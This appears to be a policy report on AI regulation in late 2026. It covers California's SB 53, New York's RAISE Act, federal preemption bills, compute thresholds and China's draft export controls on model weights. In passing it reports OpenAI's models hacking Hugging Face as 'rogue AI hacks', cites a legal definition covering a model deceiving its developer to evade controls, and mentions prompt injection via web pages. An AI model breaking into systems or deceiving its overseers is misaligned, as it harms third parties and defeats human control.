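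New York requires large developers to file the names of their significant owners, which for a private company means anyone who owns at least 5 per cent. The US chip rules on ownership apply to the buyer rather than the seller.

Only large developers face the penalties in the table. A start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money would have to report an incident, but neither act sets a fine for not reporting it. Even large developers face small fines. A company just above the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue for a first violation, while the EU's maximum fine for that company would be at least 15 times as large.

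### The break-in that SB 53 missed

SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

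Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The unfair-practices law has no compute or revenue test, so the state could also use it against a much smaller company.

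### Four firms outside the laws

The table applies the two tests to four imaginary firms that do business in both states.

| Firm | Trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP? | Revenue above $500 million? | Duties under either act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that resells access to other developers' models | No | Yes | None |
| Firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for lawyers | Probably not | No | Probably none |
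| Hospital group that uses a chatbot to answer patients | No | Yes | None |
| Start-up that builds a coding agent on a rented model | No | No | None |

Revenue makes no difference unless the firm has also trained a frontier model, so the hospital group is outside however large it is.

New York's act requires only large frontier developers to file ownership information, so the cloud company, as a reseller, has little reason to worry about the penalty for not filing. Read alone, the penalty clause would cover resellers, because it sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model in the state without a current ownership filing, and the act defines deploying as making a model available to others.

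A firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model is the hardest case. Suppose the model took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and the firm adds 10<sup>22</sup>. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power "the person has used", which would be only the firm's 10<sup>22</sup>. Another clause counts the original training run towards a model's total, and a strict official could use it to classify the firm as a frontier developer. The narrower reading is more likely to prevail, because the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But that reading would also exempt some firms that retrain models very heavily. A firm that used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to modify someone else's 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model would become a provider under the EU's one-third rule but would not be a frontier developer in California.

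All four firms still have to obey general law. In 2025 Bonta issued two legal advisories telling businesses and healthcare entities that develop, sell or use AI that existing California laws apply to them, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The hospital must follow medical privacy and negligence law, no matter who made its chatbot. If the start-up's agent damages a customer's systems, the customer can sue the start-up.

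Some newer laws target downstream firms. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, regulates *companion chatbots*, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available to Californians. That firm must establish users' ages or treat them all as children, who are limited to two hours a day by default. The hospital's question-answering service would probably be exempt as a business tool, but a chatbot meant to keep lonely patients company might not be.

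### Federal attempts to override the states

The technology industry wants one national rulebook for AI but so far does not have one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, but this did not repeal any state law.

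Political pressure has been more effective. A Utah bill with the same 10<sup>26</sup> and $500 million thresholds passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly cover. It would not affect state rules for deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). California could then write new safety rules for a hospital that uses AI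 but not for OpenAI, the opposite of its approach in SB 53.

The bill would also let the federal government restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes this as the only way any federal actor could restrict a model on such grounds. That would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to shut down a model by letter, as Howard Lutnick did with Anthropic's in June.

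Trahan published a new summary on 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. This version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead alone. If the new version passed, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline unless the federal deadline were stricter.

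### How a model improves after its developer has sold it

The main technical objection to both laws is that they use training compute to identify dangerous models. Goemans and colleagues use the term *non-model gains* for improvements that don't come from training compute, and they name three sources.

The first is computing power at run time, which a model can use to make many attempts at a problem, compare them and work from the best. With one such method, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

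The second is the system around the model, which developers call *scaffolding*. This software breaks up a task, gives the model tools and lets several copies work together. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for cyber espionage. A working scaffold is easy to copy, since anyone who knows its design can rebuild it without the model's weights.

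The third is access to restricted material, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as 1,000 times more training compute would have. At that rate, a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could perform like one trained with

10<sup>23</sup> × 1,000 = 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP,

which is California's threshold, although only in the speciality the data covered.

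The paper takes these figures from other people's experiments to support its argument. The Qwen result is less alarming than it sounds, because o3-mini dates from January 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since. Some of the paper's other examples, including Big Sleep and the best-known agents, ran on models at or near the frontier, which suggests that rules on the strongest models still cover the most dangerous systems. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level even if the limit stays where it was. That is a good reason to supplement the threshold rather than abolish it.

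SB 53's compute count includes fine-tuning, but only fine-tuning done by "the developer". Ansari notes that no existing threshold imposes obligations on running a model. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027. It could propose a test that includes run-time computing or measured abilities, though only the legislature could adopt it.

### Proposed remedies

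Goemans and colleagues would keep the rules on models and add several layers to them. Developers would test what someone with a given budget and amount of time could get out of a model, rather than search for the absolute limit of what it can do. They would test again after release whenever outsiders found a better technique. This is the easiest proposal to adopt, because the added work would fall on firms that already have testing teams.

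The other layers involve more parties:

- **Systems.** A company whose product is much more capable than the model inside it would test the product and add safeguards, as model developers do now.
- **Organisations.** Regulators would look at a company's internal controls, and might require it to register or get authorisation. Large companies could bear this more easily than small ones.
- **Agents.** Each AI agent would have an identifier and limits on what it could reach.
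- **Society.** Governments would make attacks harder to carry out, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms for controlling models as they run. Fifteen already exist in commercial products, but they work mainly when the company running the model cooperates.

### Should downstream developers have duties of their own?

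The best argument for regulating companies that build on frontier models is that they are often the only ones who can fix a fault. Suppose a start-up's coding agent has permission to change customers' live servers, and it deletes a database. The start-up chose the permissions and could have required a person to approve the deletion, while the model's developer may not know the agent exists. Goemans and colleagues therefore think that a company that greatly increases a model's abilities should take at least some responsibility for the risk. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if customers took over part of its burden, but the argument does not depend on that.

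The start-up cannot repair other faults itself. If the model follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, the start-up can add a filter, but only the developer can retrain the model. A duty on the start-up alone would then punish it for a fault it could not repair.

At present, the two acts may leave no one responsible for a serious harm caused by an agent that a start-up has built on a frontier developer's model. SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, and New York's act lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible. If the start-up's scaffold made the agent dangerous, the developer has a defence, and neither act gives the start-up any duties. The victim would have to rely on general law, which usually helps only after the damage is done.

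One argument against regulating downstream developers is that there are a great many of them and most add nothing dangerous. Goemans and colleagues agree that frontier safety practices would make little sense for a language-learning app, and acknowledge that it would be difficult to pick out the few firms that matter. Large firms can also absorb the cost of regulation more easily. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, that small businesses might withdraw from states whose rules were too hard to follow. This would be a strong objection to 50 different state laws on fine-tuning and agents, but it is a weak one to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which bind a small business only if it has trained a frontier model or started to.

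Colorado's experience suggests that such laws are also hard to sustain. Its 2024 AI Act put duties on firms that used AI for important decisions, as well as on developers. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a lighter law based on giving notice.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams et al., 2025), as Ansari summarises it, treats downstream developers as an essential part of the chain but recommends starting with voluntary guidance and upstream duties. This order makes sense if the upstream duties deal with what customers do to a model, but California's barely do. A developer must publish the model's intended uses and restrictions, but it doesn't have to give a start-up the technical documentation that the EU requires, and SB 53 doesn't expressly require it to limit risky modifications.

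A modest next step would be to extend incident reporting to firms that build agents. If the start-up's agent broke into another company's computers, the start-up would probably be the first to know, but SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone. California already has to accept reports from the public, on a form that asks for little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Requiring these firms to fill in the same form would cost them far less than a safety framework. The legislature would also have to widen the definition of an incident, which now excludes break-ins that injure nobody, even when OpenAI's own models commit them.

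## China's draft export controls and openly released models

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the country's largest models. Chinese developers already publish many such weights for anyone to download, and the draft largely leaves published models alone. Controls on AI sales are hardest to apply to published models, because there may be no sale to regulate and the developer cannot take back copies people already have.

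### Which technologies the draft covers

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its US business to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The new draft would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

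The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical systems, high-performance agents for defence and government systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence. There would be exceptions for data that is lawfully public and, under further conditions, for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data.

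A licence would also be necessary to export the core technology of a leading model, including its weights, source code and architecture. A model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for performance, amount of use, safety or certain other measures.

The Straits Times treats the parameter test as applying only to models trained on important data, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the parameter test and training on important data as separate grounds.

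The FLOP test currently covers no models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest training runs behind released Chinese models at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test covers four models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Developers short of chips often build models that use only a small part of the network for each task, so a model can be very large without needing proportionally more computing power to train.

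But a developer chooses how large to make its model. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The top-ten test might still cover it, since the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

### What would count as an export

China's commerce ministry says the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reproduces the ministry's answers. Suppose a Beijing developer has a 3-trillion-parameter model and wants customers in Germany. The draft would treat the developer's options as follows.

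| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model from servers in China through a website, app or API | Not an export |
| Copies the weights to its own cloud servers in Frankfurt | An export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Gives unpublished weights to a German bank to run itself | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | An export that qualifies for an automatic licence |
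| Helps the bank run weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

A developer would therefore face more scrutiny for giving the weights privately to one bank than for releasing them to everyone. The ministry says it would approve open releases almost as soon as developers reported them. However, Akin notes that the government has not released all the details of these simplified procedures, so it may still attach conditions.

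China's draft treats APIs in the opposite way to the United States, where the Commerce Department in June required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models even though the weights never left the company's control. Under the draft, a developer could serve users worldwide from Beijing without a licence. It might not have enough chips there to do so, which is one reason the rules on overseas servers matter.

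### Safety or protection of technology

The ministry gives safety as a main reason for the controls. It says hackers or hostile groups could attack critical infrastructure with tools that write malicious code, and that the controls will help keep AI under human control. It also says it wants to encourage open-source development.

These aims conflict when a dangerous model is openly released. A criminal who could not buy a Chinese model's weights could download them once the developer published them. The ban on tools that write malicious code addresses part of the danger, but a general-purpose model can also write such code.

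*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, argues that openness improves safety because testing a model costs far less than training one, so many more people can look for faults. That is true, but the developer cannot repair copies that other people are already running.

The draft makes more sense as a way to stop valuable technology from leaving in private deals. ChinaTalk connects it to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. The Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, the government could use export controls to block a similar sale, even if the company had moved abroad.

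### What already applies

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology. The requirement also applies to exports already under way. It covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. JT&N warns companies not to confuse registration with a licence.

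ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the government wants better information before it decides what to license. Exporters must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). A published model has no particular recipient or destination, but the form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

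DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to the CCTV-linked account. Since no DeepSeek model has 2 trillion parameters, the company may have registered because of the top-ten test or to be safe. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so registration has not stopped leading models from being released.

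The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal. The registration duty continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### When nobody has to buy the model

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, every product built on it lost access that night. If Moonshot withdrew Kimi K3, companies that had already downloaded it could keep using it. They could also retrain it, remove its safeguards and sell the result, subject to a licence that Moonshot might struggle to enforce.

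Britain's AI Security Institute says openly released models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). The institute also sees benefits for users, who can keep their data on their own machines and need not worry that the provider will change the model or shut it down. Shivam warns that Indian businesses face uncertainty over future Chinese releases, but Beijing cannot take away the models they already have (*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026).

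Most businesses still buy access to openly released models, because they don't own suitable hardware and pay a hosting company to run the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that the hosting company Fireworks handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A government could make hosting companies check their customers or block dangerous requests. But it would have to deal with many companies instead of one developer, and a customer that disliked the checks could move to another host or buy its own machines.

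### How three regimes treat published weights

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights, classified as 4E091, under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

BIS never enforced its export control on model weights and removed it in November 2026, a month after China proposed its own. BIS also removed a related rule that extended the control to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight.

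The EU's AI Act exempts openly released models from its documentation duties but not from its duties on copyright and training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and must license the model so that anyone can use, change and redistribute it. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large users to get separate permission.

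The EU AI Act's exemption for openly released models does not apply to models with systemic risk. The largest Chinese models used about twice the training compute that puts a model in that class, so their developers would have to meet all of the Act's duties, even though the models fall well below China's own FLOP threshold.

| | China's draft | EU AI Act | US control 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Sending core technology abroad | Placing a model on the EU market | Exporting closed weights |
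| Training threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, among other tests | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for systemic risk | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Published weights | Outside the controls; automatic licence for the release itself | Exempt from some duties, unless the model has systemic risk | Exempt |
| Status in December 2026 | Draft, with registration in force | In force | Removed without being enforced |

Of the three, only the EU gives developers continuing duties after an open release, if the model has systemic risk. The Commission could order such a model off the EU market, which would stop European hosting companies from selling access to it. But it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

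### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index of AI ability.

On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

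Claude Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach Ergo's level. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to it. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the index.

That does not mean it is better at breaking into computers, which was the government's concern. In October Epoch AI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its measure of cyber ability, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap holds, an open model will match the best closed models of June around the turn of the year. The AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The institute may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune them for the tests.

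Raschka's method leaves out models that developers use only internally, so the gap with the best models inside American companies may be larger. Still, if a rule only limits access to a closed model, the people it excludes will probably have to wait just three to seven months before they can download a comparable one.

### How many chips it takes to run one

The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, far more than any single chip can hold. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for heavy use. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up with 64 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026).

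Most people who download Kimi K3 cannot run it, though a medium-sized company can. Smaller models need less hardware but are weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

The November rule on rented chips limits such use only at a fairly large scale. If each GB300 has the same TPP as a B300, eight of them have

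8 × 54,000 = 432,000 TPP,

so a foreign data centre could rent a Chinese company enough chips for 27 copies of Kimi K3 before its supplier needed a licence:

12,000,000 ÷ 432,000 ≈ 27.8.

That would be plenty for the staff of a large firm but far too little for a chatbot with tens of millions of users.

Training a model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about the most used for any released Chinese model, would take roughly 6,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Together, those chips have about 240 times the computing power of the eight GB300s.

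### What chip controls still limit

Ansari cites Alexander's argument that open-weight models make control through a few suppliers partly obsolete, because running a model no longer depends on a small number of cloud companies. Ansari adds that a hosting company's filters can still work after someone has retrained a model to remove its built-in controls, but a person who runs the model privately avoids both.

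Developers still need computing power to train the next open model. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all of that access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also reports that Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has missed its planned November release and could slip into 2027.

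These reports come from unnamed sources, and the forecast for Moonshot assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule does not impose. Safeguards against distillation also contributed to the delays, so the effect of chip controls alone is uncertain. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. He expects the safeguards to affect updates to existing models first, and the limits on computing power to have a major impact on the large training runs behind new models.

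China's own chips may fill part of the gap. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

Even if export controls stopped Chinese developers from releasing any models, open models would still be available because American companies publish them too. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro and every other Chinese model, the best open model would be Ergo, and the gap between open models and the closed frontier would be about six months instead of three. Controls on China's access to chips can therefore currently delay the best open model by about three months. They could have a larger effect on China's ability to offer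 AI to hundreds of millions of people, which takes many more chips than running a single copy.

Chip controls are least effective against a small group that wants to misuse a model. The group can rent suitable machines by the hour from many providers instead of buying them. Schemes that check only the largest cloud customers would miss a customer renting eight chips, and the developer of the downloaded model would not know the group existed.
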